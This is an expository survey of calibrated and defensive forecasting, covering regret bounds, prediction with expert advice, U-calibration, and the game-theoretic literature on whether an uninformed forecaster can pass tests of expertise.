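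Players must always break ties between equally good moves in the same way. In matching pennies, one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Suppose both players always forecast a 50% chance that the other will play heads, which makes heads and tails equally good, and both play heads on even rounds and tails on odd ones. The forecasts are calibrated, but the coins always match, and the losing player would gain by playing tails whenever they played heads, or heads whenever they played tails.

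Each player can become calibrated without the other's cooperation by using randomised forecasts. In almost every game, calibrated players can end up at any correlated equilibrium, so the result does not extend to Nash equilibrium. To show this, Foster and Vohra choose a sequence of moves whose joint frequencies match the given correlated equilibrium. Before each move, each player's forecast is the distribution of the other's moves given the player's own scheduled move. These forecasts are calibrated, and following the schedule is a best response to them.

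### When nearly calibrated forecasts mislead

People who act at a sharp threshold can make bad decisions even when the forecasts have a small smooth calibration error. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) gives an example in which a forecaster says 50.01% on half the days, all of them dry, and 49.99% on the other half, all of them wet. Moving each forecast by 0.01 percentage points, to 50%, would make the forecasts perfectly calibrated. But someone who carries an umbrella only when the forecast is above 50% makes the wrong decision every day.

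People can protect themselves by adding random noise to the forecast before acting on it. If the noise is uniform between $-1$ and $+1$ percentage points, this person carries an umbrella on 50.5% of the dry days and 49.5% of the wet ones, and so is wrong about half the time, as with a constant forecast of 50%.

In general, let the noise lie between $-\sigma$ and $\sigma$, and let $z$ be the noisy forecast, cut off at 0 and 1. With losses between 0 and 1, the regret against any fixed alternative rule is at most the sum of $g(z_t)(y_t-z_t)$, where $g$ is the difference between two values of $\Delta$ and lies between $-2$ and $2$. The function $g$ may jump, but averaging it over the noise gives a function of the original forecast with slope at most $2/\sigma$. Its weighted sum of residuals is therefore at most $2/\sigma$ times the smooth error. The noise itself adds at most $\sigma$ per round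 on average, so

$$\text{expected regret} \;\le\; \frac{2}{\sigma}\times\text{smooth error} + \sigma T .$$

The kernel algorithm K29\* keeps the smooth error below 816 over a million rounds. The best choice of $\sigma$ is then about 0.04, and the regret is at most about 0.08 per round.

With the best $\sigma$, the regret per round is proportional to the square root of the smooth error per round. Hartline and colleagues prove that no way of altering the forecasts without seeing the outcomes can guarantee a better rate. Even with a total smooth error of order $\sqrt T$, adding noise this way guarantees a total regret only of order $T^{3/4}$, whereas Hu and Wu's forecaster achieves about $\sqrt T$. But adding noise has the advantage that the forecaster can publish deterministic forecasts and let the people who use them add the noise. The adversary may see the published forecast, but not the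 decision, before choosing the outcome.

*The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) extends the comparison to other forecasters. Someone who trusts the noisy forecasts does almost as well as someone who adds noise to another forecaster's predictions and then applies any rule to them. The guarantee weakens as the smooth calibration error or the distance between the two sets of forecasts grows.

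### From low regret back to calibration

Methods that keep regret low can also produce calibrated forecasts. *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent* (Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan, 2010) shows how to convert any no-regret method into a method for Blackwell's approachability problem, and vice versa.

Suppose the player wants an average payoff vector with no positive entry. On each round, a low-regret learner proposes nonnegative weights $\theta_t$ of length at most 1. The player then chooses a randomised move for which the weighted payoff $\theta_t\cdot c_t$ is at most zero on average, which Blackwell's condition makes possible. Low regret means that no fixed weights would have collected much more than the proposed ones, so for every $\theta$

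$$\theta\cdot\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t \;\le\; \text{regret}$$

on average. If the average payoff had a large positive entry, putting all the weight on it would violate this inequality. With the payoffs from Foster's 1999 proof, this makes the forecasts calibrated.

For the converse, let the payoff vector list how much less each fixed action would have lost than the player did on the current round. The player has no regret if the average of these vectors approaches the set of vectors with no positive entries.

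This equivalence is between methods, and *Rate-Preserving Reductions for Blackwell Approachability* (2024) examines whether it also preserves their speed. A particular record of forecasts can still have low regret without being calibrated. For example, if wet and dry days alternate, forecasting a 75% chance of rain on the wet days and 25% on the dry days beats every constant forecast under the Brier score, but the forecasts are not calibrated.

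A closer link appears if we compare the forecaster with experts who adjust her forecasts. Derr and Williamson (2024), in *Four Facets of Forecast Felicity*, imagine a gambler who may make any bet that the forecaster does not expect to lose money on. Calibration and regret then correspond to two types of bet:

- A calibration bet pays a multiple of $y-p$.
- A regret bet pays a positive multiple of $(y-p)^2-(y-e)^2$, the forecaster's Brier penalty minus that of an expert who said $e$.

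Expanding the squares shows how they are related:

$$(y-p)^2-(y-e)^2 = 2(e-p)(y-p)-(e-p)^2 .$$

A regret bet is a calibration bet minus a fee, and the fee becomes negligible when the expert's forecast is close to the forecaster's. Suppose the forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain. A calibration bet pays $+0.5$ if it rains and $-0.5$ if it does not. A regret bet based on an expert who says 60%, scaled up five times, pays $+0.45$ or $-0.55$. With an expert who says 51% and a scale of 50, it pays $+0.495$ or $-0.505$.

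Derr and Williamson prove that calibration bets are the strongest the gambler can make, and that regret bets can come arbitrarily close to them. Any calibration error therefore appears as regret against a suitable expert, such as one who states the observed frequencies.

### Treating outcomes as draws from the forecasts

Defensive forecasting can also guarantee low regret directly. Perdomo and Recht derive the guarantee from a simple lemma. Let $f(p,y)$ be any quantity that depends on the forecast and the outcome, such as your loss if you act on the forecast. Since $y$ is either 0 or 1, $f(p,y) = f(p,0) + y\,[f(p,1)-f(p,0)]$. The actual total therefore differs from the total expected under the forecasts by

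$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[f(p_t,1)-f(p_t,0)\big](y_t-p_t).$$

This is a weighted sum of residuals, which a defensive forecaster can keep small. For this quantity, the record then looks as though each outcome had occurred at random with its announced probability, even if an adversary chose every outcome. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues call this property outcome indistinguishability.

To keep your regret low, the forecaster needs to pass only two tests. Let $a_t$ be your best response to $p_t$, and let $B$ be the largest absolute value of $\Delta_a$ for any action. The first test weights the residuals by $\Delta_{a_t}$, and the second weights them all by $B$. The corresponding kernel is at most $2B^2$, so K29 keeps each weighted sum to at most $B\sqrt{2T}$. The regret bound follows in three steps:

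1. By the first test, your actual total loss exceeds the loss expected under the forecasts by at most $B\sqrt{2T}$.
2. The expected loss of your best responses is no higher than that of any fixed action.
3. By the second test, the expected loss of a fixed action exceeds its actual loss by at most $B\sqrt{2T}$.

Together these give

$$\text{regret} \;\le\; 2B\sqrt{2T}.$$

For the Brier score, $B = 1$, so the regret over 10,000 rounds is at most 283, or 0.028 per round. Combining the two tests into one lowers the bound to $2B\sqrt T$, and K29\* halves that to $B\sqrt T$.

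The forecaster can also compete with rules that use side information. Suppose $x_t$ is a vector of length at most 1, and she competes with all linear predictions $w\cdot x_t$ where $w$ also has length at most 1. Testing the residuals against a constant, the forecast and each entry of $x_t$ keeps her Brier regret below $7.75\sqrt T$. She can also get smooth calibration by adding the tests for it to the same kernel. But low regret guarantees only that her forecasts are about as good as the best rule in the comparison, so it has little value if no linear rule predicts the weather well.

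### Decisions that jump at a threshold

The argument requires $\Delta_{a}$ for the best response to change continuously with the forecast. This holds for the Brier score, where the best response to $p$ is $p$ and $\Delta = 1-2p$. For the umbrella decision, $\Delta$ jumps from 1 to 0 at 35%. Skeptic's stake may then be positive up to 35% and negative above it, so the forecaster can't announce a probability that makes the stake zero.

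No deterministic method can avoid this problem. Chernov (2010), in *Prediction with Expert Advice and Game-Theoretic Supermartingales*, gives an example in which a learner must predict 0 or 1 and the adversary always chooses the opposite, so the learner makes $T$ errors in $T$ rounds. An expert who always says 0 and another who always says 1 make $T$ errors between them, so the better one makes at most $T/2$, and the learner's regret is at least $T/2$.

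In the umbrella example, the adversary makes it rain on exactly the days you leave the umbrella at home. If you carry it on a fraction $u$ of the days, your average daily loss is $0.65(1-u)$ higher than if you always carried it, and $0.35u$ higher than if you never did. Whatever $u$ is, one of these differences is at least 0.2275.

If the adversary cannot see your decision in advance, you can restore continuity by randomizing the decision near the threshold. For example, your probability of carrying the umbrella might rise steadily from 0 at a forecast of 34.9% to 1 at 35.1%. The forecaster uses your average $\Delta$, which is now continuous. Within this range, the wrong choice adds at most 0.001 to your loss on average. The regret bound does not depend on how steeply $\Delta$ changes, so you can make the range as narrow as you like. A narrower range does require more precise forecasts.

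### Prediction with expert advice

Defensive forecasting gives much smaller regret for some losses when the comparison is with a finite number of experts. Vovk (2007), in *Defensive forecasting for optimal prediction with expert advice*, considers $K$ experts who announce their forecasts before the forecaster does. Let $L_t$ be her total loss so far and $L_t^k$ that of expert $k$. She defends against a Skeptic whose capital is

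$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp\big(\eta\,(L_t - L_t^k)\big).$$

This capital is large if any expert has done much better than she has. For the total Brier penalty with $\eta = 2$, and for the logarithmic score with $\eta = 1$, Vovk shows that its expected value under her forecast never increases. It also changes continuously with the forecast, so she can choose forecasts that keep it from ever exceeding 1. Each term in the sum is then at most $K$, and taking logarithms gives

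$$L_T \;\le\; L_T^k + \frac{\ln K}{\eta} \qquad\text{for every expert } k .$$

With ten experts, her total Brier penalty exceeds that of the best one by at most 1.15, however long the game lasts.

For the logarithmic score, the method is the same as Bayes' rule. Suppose two experts start with equal weight and give rain probabilities of 80% and 40% on the first day. The forecaster then says 60%, and Skeptic's capital stays at 1 whether or not it rains. If it does rain, the first expert has twice the second's weight on the next day, because he gave rain twice the probability.

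The standard method for this problem is the Aggregating Algorithm, which Vovk introduced in 1990. It gives each expert a weight proportional to $\exp(-\eta L_{t-1}^k)$ and looks for a forecast $p$ such that, for both outcomes,

$$\ell(p,y) \;\le\; -\frac1\eta\ln\sum_k w_k \exp\big(-\eta\,\ell(g_k,y)\big),$$

where $w_k$ is the expert's share of the total weight and $g_k$ the expert's forecast. Chernov, Kalnishkan and colleagues (2010), in *Supermartingales in Prediction with Expert Advice*, show that this is exactly the condition that Skeptic's capital does not grow. In the standard setting, the two methods therefore have the same guarantees and make the same predictions. The bound $(\ln K)/\eta$ is also the best possible. Simply averaging the experts' forecasts with exponential weights is not as good, and for the Brier score it gives a bound of $2\ln K$ instead of $\tfrac12\ln K$.

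A loss is called mixable if the Aggregating Algorithm can always find such a forecast for some $\eta$. The penalty $|p-y|$ is not mixable. For bounded losses that are not mixable, *Prediction with Advice of Unknown Number of Experts* (2014) gives a defensive forecasting regret bound of $\sqrt{2T\ln K}$ for $K$ experts over $T$ rounds, which is twice the optimal bound. With ten experts and a million rounds, the defensive forecasting bound is about 2,150.

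Defensive forecasting also works with experts who second-guess the forecaster. Such an expert announces a rule for adjusting the forecaster's prediction, such as moving it a quarter of the way towards 50%, which might help if the forecaster tends to be overconfident. The bound stays the same if each rule is continuous. Vovk was unsure whether the Aggregating Algorithm could handle these experts, but Chernov and colleagues later used a fixed point theorem to adapt it.

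Second-guessing experts make the step from low regret to calibration explicit. Let $I(p)$ be a continuous weight around 30%, and let an expert raise each forecast by $\delta I(p)$, stopping at 100%. Since the forecaster's total Brier penalty exceeds the expert's by at most $\tfrac12\ln K$, the identity behind Derr and Williamson's bets gives

$$\sum_{t} I(p_t)(y_t-p_t) \;\le\; \frac{\ln K}{4\delta} + \frac{\delta}{2}\sum_t I(p_t)^2 .$$

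Another expert lowers the forecasts to test for the opposite error. With eleven weights, there are 22 experts. If $\delta = 0.02$ and the forecasts near some value have a total weight of 10,000, their average residual is at most about 1.4 percentage points, compared with 3.5 percentage points for the calibration strategy with 22 betting accounts.

### Forecasting for unknown decision makers

A public forecaster serves many people without knowing their losses. In *U-Calibration*, Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023) show that a good Brier score does not guarantee that all of them do well by trusting her forecasts. Suppose it rains on half the days, and a forecaster who says only 0% or 100% is right on 80% of both the wet and the dry days. Her Brier score is 0.2, better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. But if carrying an umbrella means a loss of 0.1 and getting wet a loss of 1, someone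 who trusts her loses an average of 0.15 per day, while someone who always carries an umbrella loses 0.1. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that every bounded proper score, used alone, has this weakness.

The U-calibration error is the largest regret, compared with the best constant forecast, under any proper score with penalties between $-1$ and $1$. Every decision with losses in that range corresponds to such a score, so if the U-calibration error is small, everyone who uses the forecasts to make such a decision has low regret. To bound the error, it is enough to check decisions that depend only on whether the forecast is above a single threshold, because the largest regret among these is at least half the U-calibration error.

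The U-calibration error is at most four times the l1 error, but it can be small when the l1 error is large. For example, suppose a forecast of 50% every day is calibrated over $T$ days. Raising it slightly on wet days and lowering it slightly on dry days increases the l1 error from 0 to about $T/2$, but makes nobody's decisions worse.

U-calibration is weaker than calibration because it compares each user's loss only with that of the best fixed action. Suppose half the days are wet, and a forecaster says 75% on wet days and 25% on dry ones. If getting wet is a loss of 1 and carrying an umbrella is a loss of 0.9, someone who trusts these forecasts never carries one. That is also the best fixed action, so this person has no regret. But they would lose 0.1 less on every wet day if they carried an umbrella whenever the forecast was 75%.

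In return, the forecaster can guarantee that the error grows more slowly. Kleinberg and colleagues achieve a U-calibration error of order $\sqrt T$, which is impossible for the l1 error. For $K$ possible outcomes they guarantee order $K\sqrt T$, and *Optimal Multiclass U-Calibration Error and Beyond* (2024) reduces this to $\sqrt{KT}$, the best possible order.

Some users could still do better by ignoring the forecaster and learning from past outcomes themselves. Under a smooth loss such as the Brier score, forecasting the past frequencies has regret of order $\log T$, while the earlier U-calibrated forecasters can have regret of order $\sqrt T$. But past frequencies can work badly for people who act at a threshold. Frongillo, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration*, addressed both cases by adding shaped noise to the forecasts. Their forecaster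 has regret of order $\log T$ for every bounded smooth proper loss, and of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, for every other bounded proper loss.

In August 2026, *Dirichlet Follow-the-Leader Closes the Gap in Simultaneous Multiclass U-Calibration* (2026) removed the extra logarithmic factors. Its forecaster guarantees an expected regret of at most $4\sqrt{KT}$ for every bounded proper loss, and still has logarithmic regret for the smooth ones. With three outcomes and a million rounds, the first bound is about 0.007 per round. This bound applies to each user's expected regret separately. The highest regret among users after the game may exceed it, because the forecaster's random draws can turn out badly for some user.

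## What a good calibration record shows about a forecaster

Suppose a forecaster gave a 30% chance of rain on each of 100 days, and it rained on 39 of them. To judge her, we need to know how far luck alone could have moved that number from the expected 30. Even a record too good to be luck doesn't show that she knows anything about the weather, because a forecaster can guarantee calibration without that knowledge.

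### How much luck to expect

If the 30% forecasts are right, the number of rainy days out of 100 has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100 \times 0.3 \times 0.7} \approx 4.6$, and the observed frequency will differ from 30% by nine percentage points or more about 6% of the time. So 39 rainy days are only weak evidence that her forecasts are miscalibrated.

Exactly 30 rainy days would not be strong evidence in her favour either. If the true chance were 35%, there would still be 30 or fewer rainy days about one time in six. We would need about 670 days with the same forecast to have an 80% chance of detecting that five-point error with an ordinary test at the 5% level. Errors in forecasts of rare events are even harder to detect. If none of 100 events with a 1% forecast happens, the true chance could still be 3%, since that would produce no events about 5% of the time.

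Very large calibration errors can be detected from a small number of forecasts. Foster and Vohra's 2011 survey, *Calibration: Respice, Adspice, Prospice*, quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock on political and economic forecasts made between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave probabilities of 65% to rosy scenarios that came true 15% of the time, and pessimists gave 70% to bleak ones that came true 12% of the time. With only twenty independent forecasts of 65%, the standard error is about 11 points, so a gap of 50 points is hard to attribute to chance.

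Luck also inflates the summary measures. Suppose a forecaster uses the ten values 5%, 15%, and so on up to 95%, on 100 days each, and every forecast equals the true probability. Her average l1 error will still be about 0.03. With ten days per value, it will be about 0.10. A reported error of 0.03 can't be interpreted without knowing how many days and forecast values it covers. A simple check is to simulate outcomes from the forecasts many times and see how large the error usually is.

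The standard errors above assume that the forecaster learned each outcome before making the next forecast. In that case, if her forecasts are right, her residuals are uncorrelated, even if wet days tend to follow wet days. The assumption fails if she forecasts 100 seats in the same election before any results are known, and one national swing can affect them all. If each pair of results has a correlation of just 0.05, the standard error for 100 forecasts of 30% rises from 4.6 percentage points to about 11.

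### Checking the record every day

An ordinary 5% test is valid for only one look at the data, at a time fixed in advance. Someone who looks ten times at equal intervals, and rejects the forecaster if any look gives a significant result, will reject a correct forecaster about 19% of the time. If they keep looking indefinitely, they will eventually reject every correct forecaster.

Skeptic's betting avoids this problem. By Ville's theorem, if the forecasts are right, the chance that his capital ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most 1 in 20, however often we look. He does need a strategy that works whether the forecasts are too high or too low. Shafer (2008), in *Using game-theoretic probability for probability judgment*, presents one that Ville devised for a fair coin, and it extends easily to a forecast of $p$. After $r$ rainy days out of $n$ with that forecast, Skeptic estimates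 the chance of rain as $\theta = (r+1)/(n+2)$ and buys $(\theta-p)/(p(1-p))$ tickets per unit of capital. Rain then multiplies his capital by $\theta/p$ and a dry day multiplies it by $(1-\theta)/(1-p)$, so after $n$ days he has

$$K_n = \frac{r!\,(n-r)!}{(n+1)!\;p^r(1-p)^{n-r}} .$$

If it rains on 39 of 100 days with a forecast of 30%, the bettor's capital is 0.76, so he has lost money. With 45 rainy days, it is 18. To have 20 or more on day 100, he needs at least 46 rainy days or at most 15. A test planned for exactly 100 days could reject the forecasts at 40 or more rainy days, or at 20 or fewer. The betting test requires more extreme counts because it allows checking the results every day.

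To test several forecast values, Skeptic splits his capital equally among separate accounts, each of which bets only on the days in one bin, as Vovk and Shafer describe. With ten accounts, one has to grow about 200-fold to bring the total to 20 times the starting capital. In the 30% bin, that takes 49 rainy days out of 100, compared with 46 for a single account. With a hundred accounts, it takes 52. The main drawback of extra bins is that each contains fewer days. The bins must also be chosen before the outcomes are seen, because choosing them afterwards can make a good forecaster look bad.

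Separate accounts can miss a small error that all the bins share. Suppose that in each of ten groups of 100 days, with forecasts from 5% to 95%, it rains on four more days than forecast. Each group is off by less than two standard errors, but the total residual is 40, with a standard error of only 13. Skeptic should therefore keep one more account that bets every day.

### Stricter calibration tests

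A forecaster whose long record passes all these tests may be a good meteorologist, or she may be using one of the methods that guarantee calibration against any adversary. Since the 1990s, economists have looked for tests that could distinguish the two.

An obvious idea is to check calibration on more groups of days. Foster and Vohra give the example of weather that repeats the pattern dry, dry, wet, wet. A forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated overall, and also on odd-numbered and even-numbered days separately. But she is miscalibrated on days that follow two dry ones, because those days are always wet.

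*Any Inspection Is Manipulable* (Lehrer, 2001) showed that an ignorant forecaster can also pass checks of this kind. *Many inspections are manipulable* (Shmaya, 2008) explains that each of Lehrer's checks uses past outcomes to pick a class of possible results and an event within that class. After a frosty day, for example, an inspector might consider only days with precipitation and compare the forecast share of snow with the actual share. Even if the inspector draws the check at random from an infinite collection, a forecaster who knows the odds of the draw can pass with probability one. She does not need to randomise, because the checks depend only on outcomes and so contain no jump at a particular forecast for the adversary to exploit.

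Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra (2003), in *Calibration with Many Checking Rules*, let the inspector select days by both the past weather and the forecast, such as days after rain with a forecast between 20% and 30%. A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass any countable list of such checks by randomising, even a list that includes every rule a computer program could carry out.

Passing every possible check would be much harder, because there are uncountably many. According to Foster and Vohra's survey, forecasts that did so would "merge" with the truth, meaning they would eventually be right about the future too. Calibration guarantees only that, at some distant date, the forecasts will agree with what has already happened.

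### Sandroni's theorem

Alvaro Sandroni proved in *The Reproducible Properties of Correct Forecasts* (2003) that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass other tests besides calibration. His theorem covers every test that passes or rejects a forecaster after a fixed number of forecasts and outcomes. Suppose that, whatever distribution generates the weather, a forecaster who announces its probabilities passes the test with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. Then someone who knows the test, but nothing about the weather, can also pass with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ on every sequence of outcomes.

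This is easy to see for a single day. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, a test can reject a forecast below 5% if it rains, or above 95% if it stays dry. It cannot reject a forecast of 50% after either outcome, because an expert who knew the chance was 50% would then fail half the time. An ignorant forecaster can therefore be sure of passing by saying 50%. Over many days, a fair test can reject somebody who always says 50%, so the ignorant forecaster has to adjust her forecasts to the record.

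The general proof uses the minimax theorem, as Hart's proof of calibration does:

1. Suppose the forecaster knows how the adversary will draw the sequence of outcomes. She announces the corresponding probabilities and passes with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, because the test is fair to experts.
2. The adversary gains nothing by choosing at random among several distributions. The result is just another distribution, and the test must be fair to an expert who knows that one too.
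3. By the minimax theorem, the forecaster therefore has a single randomised strategy that passes with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ against every adversary.

Vovk and Shafer derive a version of the theorem from betting, for forecasts on a finite grid. Let $V = 1$ at the end of the game if the test rejects the forecasts and $V = 0$ if it passes them. Working backwards from the last day, let the value of $V$ before each round be

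$$\max_p \big[\,p\,V(p,\text{rain}) + (1-p)\,V(p,\text{dry})\,\big].$$

Before the first round, $V$ is the highest probability with which the test could reject correct forecasts, so it is at most $\varepsilon$. Skeptic can bet so that his capital is always at least $V$ divided by this starting value, and a rejection multiplies his capital by at least $1/\varepsilon$. A forecaster who randomises so that Skeptic gains nothing on average keeps the chance of rejection to at most $\varepsilon$. The calculation is explicit, but the number of possible records grows exponentially with the number of days.

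Keeping the test secret may not help, because a random choice among fair tests is itself a fair test, and a forecaster who knows the odds of each can pass it. Secrecy can make a difference if she doesn't know the odds, as Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) show with an artificial example in *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests*. The example has two days, so there are four possible records, and a test need only pass a true expert with probability 3/8. Each record has a test that rejects the forecaster only if that record occurs and she gave it a probability below 5/8. She can give at least 5/8 to only one record, so however she randomises, some record gets that much with probability at most 1/4. A tester who knows her method can choose the test for that record, and if the record occurs, she passes with probability at most 1/4. If she knew the tester's method instead, she could pass with a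 probability close to 3/8.

### Tests that never have to end

Sandroni's theorem requires a verdict by a fixed date. Olszewski and Sandroni remove this requirement, but their expert must submit a complete theory before the first day, including what she would forecast after every possible record. This gives the tester much more to examine than a list of daily forecasts. Yet an ignorant expert can choose any number of days in advance, say a million, and very probably avoid rejection until then. To prove this, they stop the test on that day, which makes it finite.

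Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg showed in 2006 that a tester with an infinite record can do better. Their test assigns each theory a set of sequences and rejects the theory if the actual sequence lies outside that set. The theory gives its set probability one, but only a topologically small set of other theories gives it positive probability. Ignorant experts could still pass the original version by randomising, and the corrected version relied on the continuum hypothesis, which the usual axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute. In *A nonmanipulable test* (2009), Olszewski and Sandroni constructed a test that ignorant experts cannot pass on every sequence.

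Even that test catches ignorant experts only in a limited sense. Suppose an expert picks any distribution, such as independent tosses of a fair coin. Olszewski and Sandroni prove that she can randomise her theory so that she very probably passes on a set of sequences to which that distribution gives almost all its probability. She can do the same for any finite list of distributions. There are always sequences that expose her, but every distribution on her list gives them a very small total probability.

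The tests also need the expert's complete theory. Shmaya proves that if forecasters announce only tomorrow's probabilities each day, as a weather service does, an ignorant one can pass any fair "Borel" test with nearly the same probability as a true expert, even on an infinite record. Borel tests include any test built from frequencies, sums and limits. Shmaya shows that some non-Borel tests can defeat an ignorant forecaster, but he obtains them from the axiom of choice, so nobody could apply one to an actual record.

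### Limits on computation and on theories

An ignorant forecaster may be unable to carry out the strategy that exists by the minimax theorem. Lance Fortnow and Vohra used this limitation in 2009 to design a test that is quick to run but hard to pass without knowing the process. The test treats the outcomes as a large number followed by a list of possible factors. It rejects a forecaster if the factors are correct and she did not give them a high probability. An expert who knows the process knows which factors are coming. An ignorant forecaster would have to factor the number herself, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that on an ordinary computer. Foster and Vohra conclude that we should be suspicious when a very complicated forecaster passes a simple test. The factoring example does not help with ordinary weather records, which contain no such puzzles.

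Another remedy is to rule out some theories in advance. Suppose we know that the chance of rain is either 80% every day or 20% every day. After enough days we can tell from the frequency of rain which is right, and an expert who had to guess beforehand will have been wrong about half the time. The minimax argument fails at its second step because the adversary can toss a coin to choose between the two theories, but an expert taking the test may not announce the mixture.

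Olszewski and Sandroni show that this gap in the set of theories is essential. If the set is closed and contains every mixture of its members, an ignorant expert can again delay rejection as long as she likes, even if everyone knows that the order of wet and dry days doesn't matter.

They also give a much larger set of theories for which a test works, excluding only those whose forecasts stay too close to 50% too often. The expert passes if the probability of the actual record under her theory is at least $K$ times its probability under tosses of a fair coin. With $K = 20$, an expert who says 80% or 20% each day, and whose probabilities are correct, has about a 98% chance of passing after 60 days. If the outcomes were tosses of a fair coin, no theory would have more than a 1/20 chance of passing, by Ville's theorem. So for every way of choosing a theory at random, there is some sequence of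 outcomes on which the chosen theory has at most a 1/20 chance of passing.

To pass this test, the expert must make money betting against somebody who always says 50%, whereas to pass a calibration test she only has to avoid losing money to Skeptic. She can avoid losses on any sequence, but she can make money only if the outcomes have a pattern and she finds it in time. The drawback is that an honest expert who knows the outcomes are fair coin tosses will fail.

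Other proposed tests also reject some true experts. Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues allow only processes that an observer will eventually learn well enough from data. Their expert must name a date by which she will be able to predict long-run frequencies, and the test checks those predictions. *Mostly Calibrated* (Feinberg and Lambert, 2011) gives a calibration test that no ignorant forecaster can be sure of passing. It rejects true experts only for a topologically small set of distributions.

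### Comparing forecasters

Choosing between two forecasters is easier than judging one alone. We can keep a running ratio of the probabilities that each assigned to what happened. If the first forecaster's probabilities are right, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 to 1 in the second's favour is at most 1 in 20. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein proved in 2008 that a comparison of this kind can identify the informed forecaster within a fixed time, unless the other's forecasts are nearly as good. Feinberg and Colin Stewart instead check whether each forecaster remains calibrated on days grouped by what the others said. A forecaster who says 50% every day fails this test if it rains on 80% of the days when her rival says 80%.

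These comparisons assume that at least one forecaster is informed. Olszewski and Sandroni showed in a separate paper that if neither is, both can produce false forecasts that pass such a test. The comparisons also assume that the uninformed forecaster can't predict her rival's forecasts. If she knows the rival's method and how the tester will compare them, she faces a known test again, and Sandroni's theorem applies.

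Foster and Hart recommend the Brier score for identifying expertise, because a forecaster cannot bring it close to zero by technique alone. The best possible long-run score for tosses of a fair coin is 0.25. But if rain usually comes in spells of exactly two days, an expert who recognises the spells can score 0.09 on the days she can predict with 90% confidence.

We cannot tell how much a forecaster knows from her score alone, since 0.20 could be excellent for one place and poor for another. Foster and Vohra make the same point about the logarithmic score. The best achievable score depends on how unpredictable the weather is, which a tester would have to know already. Scores are therefore useful for comparing forecasters, or for comparing one forecaster with a simple rule.

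Such comparisons also need long records. Suppose the chance of rain is 20% on half the days and 40% on the others, and an expert always knows which. On average, her Brier score is 0.01 better than that of someone who always says 30%. This advantage takes about 320 days to reach twice its standard error.

When money depends on the score, the people being judged will also look for its weaknesses. Foster and Vohra discuss fund managers, whom investors often judge by the Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk that works well if returns follow a bell curve. A manager can use derivatives to earn steady profits while hiding the risk of a rare, enormous loss, and may look skilled for years. Foster and Vohra describe an alternative measure on which a manager without information cannot expect to gain by departing from a benchmark portfolio.

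### What the guarantee means

The literature on testing experts assumes that some process generates the weather and that an expert knows that process. On this view, guaranteed calibration discredits the calibration test, because a forecaster can pass it without knowing the process. Olszewski and Sandroni write that a test open to manipulation "has essentially no capacity to reject a strategic expert". Foster and Vohra take Sandroni's theorem as evidence against the idea that data alone can verify a theory.

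Vovk and Shafer define good probabilities as ones that nobody can get rich by betting against, without assuming that there is a true process. A method that guarantees this therefore does what they want from a forecaster. Shafer says the forecasts are valid insofar as they pass statistical tests. The forecaster needs an agreed series of similar cases that includes today's case. If there is no such series, as when a single witness says a colleague has paid his coffee bill, Shafer thinks we have to weigh the evidence by other means.

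Vovk and Shafer suggest calling the probabilities from defensive forecasting "descriptions of the past rather than predictions of the future", since the method succeeds whatever happens. They also conclude that the claim that some unknown distribution governs the weather has very little content, because suitable forecasts can make any sequence look random. Naming the distribution in advance makes the claim meaningful, since the outcomes may refute it.

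Perdomo and Recht describe defensive forecasting as bookkeeping, in which each forecast corrects for past errors. They separate the calculation from the assumption that the future will resemble the past. One can always compute a basketball player's past free-throw rate, but no statistic of past throws can show that the rate will hold for the next one. Defensive forecasting's guarantee covers only the calculation. The forecasts' usefulness depends on that assumption and on whether the chosen measure of error captures what people need.

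In *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (2013), the philosopher Gordon Belot argued that every deterministic forecasting rule is miscalibrated on almost all sequences, in the topological sense. After any finite record, the weather can still start to turn out opposite to the forecasts, as in Dawid's example. If this goes on for long enough, the average l1 error rises above 0.4. Sequences on which this happens again and again therefore lie arbitrarily close to every sequence, and the rest form a topologically small set. Yet by Dawid's theorem, a coherent Bayesian is certain of being calibrated, and Belot sees this as a problem for the view that Bayesians are rational.

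How serious the problem is depends on what "almost all" should mean. In a topologically typical sequence, the running frequency of rain keeps swinging between nearly 0% and nearly 100%. A fair coin produces such a sequence with probability zero. Belot's result is also compatible with the guarantee that a forecaster can achieve calibration by randomising. Once she has made all her random draws, she is following a deterministic rule that fails on typical sequences. But if the sequence is fixed before she draws, only a negligible share of the possible draws give a rule that fails on it.

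Economists who test experts disagree with Vovk and Shafer about whether good forecasts require an understanding of the weather. Neither side disputes the other's theorems or thinks that passing a known test proves such understanding. The economists want to know whom to believe or hire, so the source of the forecasts is what matters most to them. Vovk and Shafer want probabilities that people can use, and they do not mind if these come from a mechanical rule.

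The two aims grow closer as the tests become stricter. Suppose Skeptic also bets according to a particular meteorological model, and the outcomes never refute that model. Vovk and Shafer point out that the forecaster can then avoid refutation only if her probabilities approach the model's, as in Dawid's result that calibrated forecasts must agree. She still has no meteorological knowledge of her own and gets what she needs from the test. Her forecasts may be good enough for deciding whether to carry an umbrella, but anyone considering hiring her should ask what she would forecast without the model.
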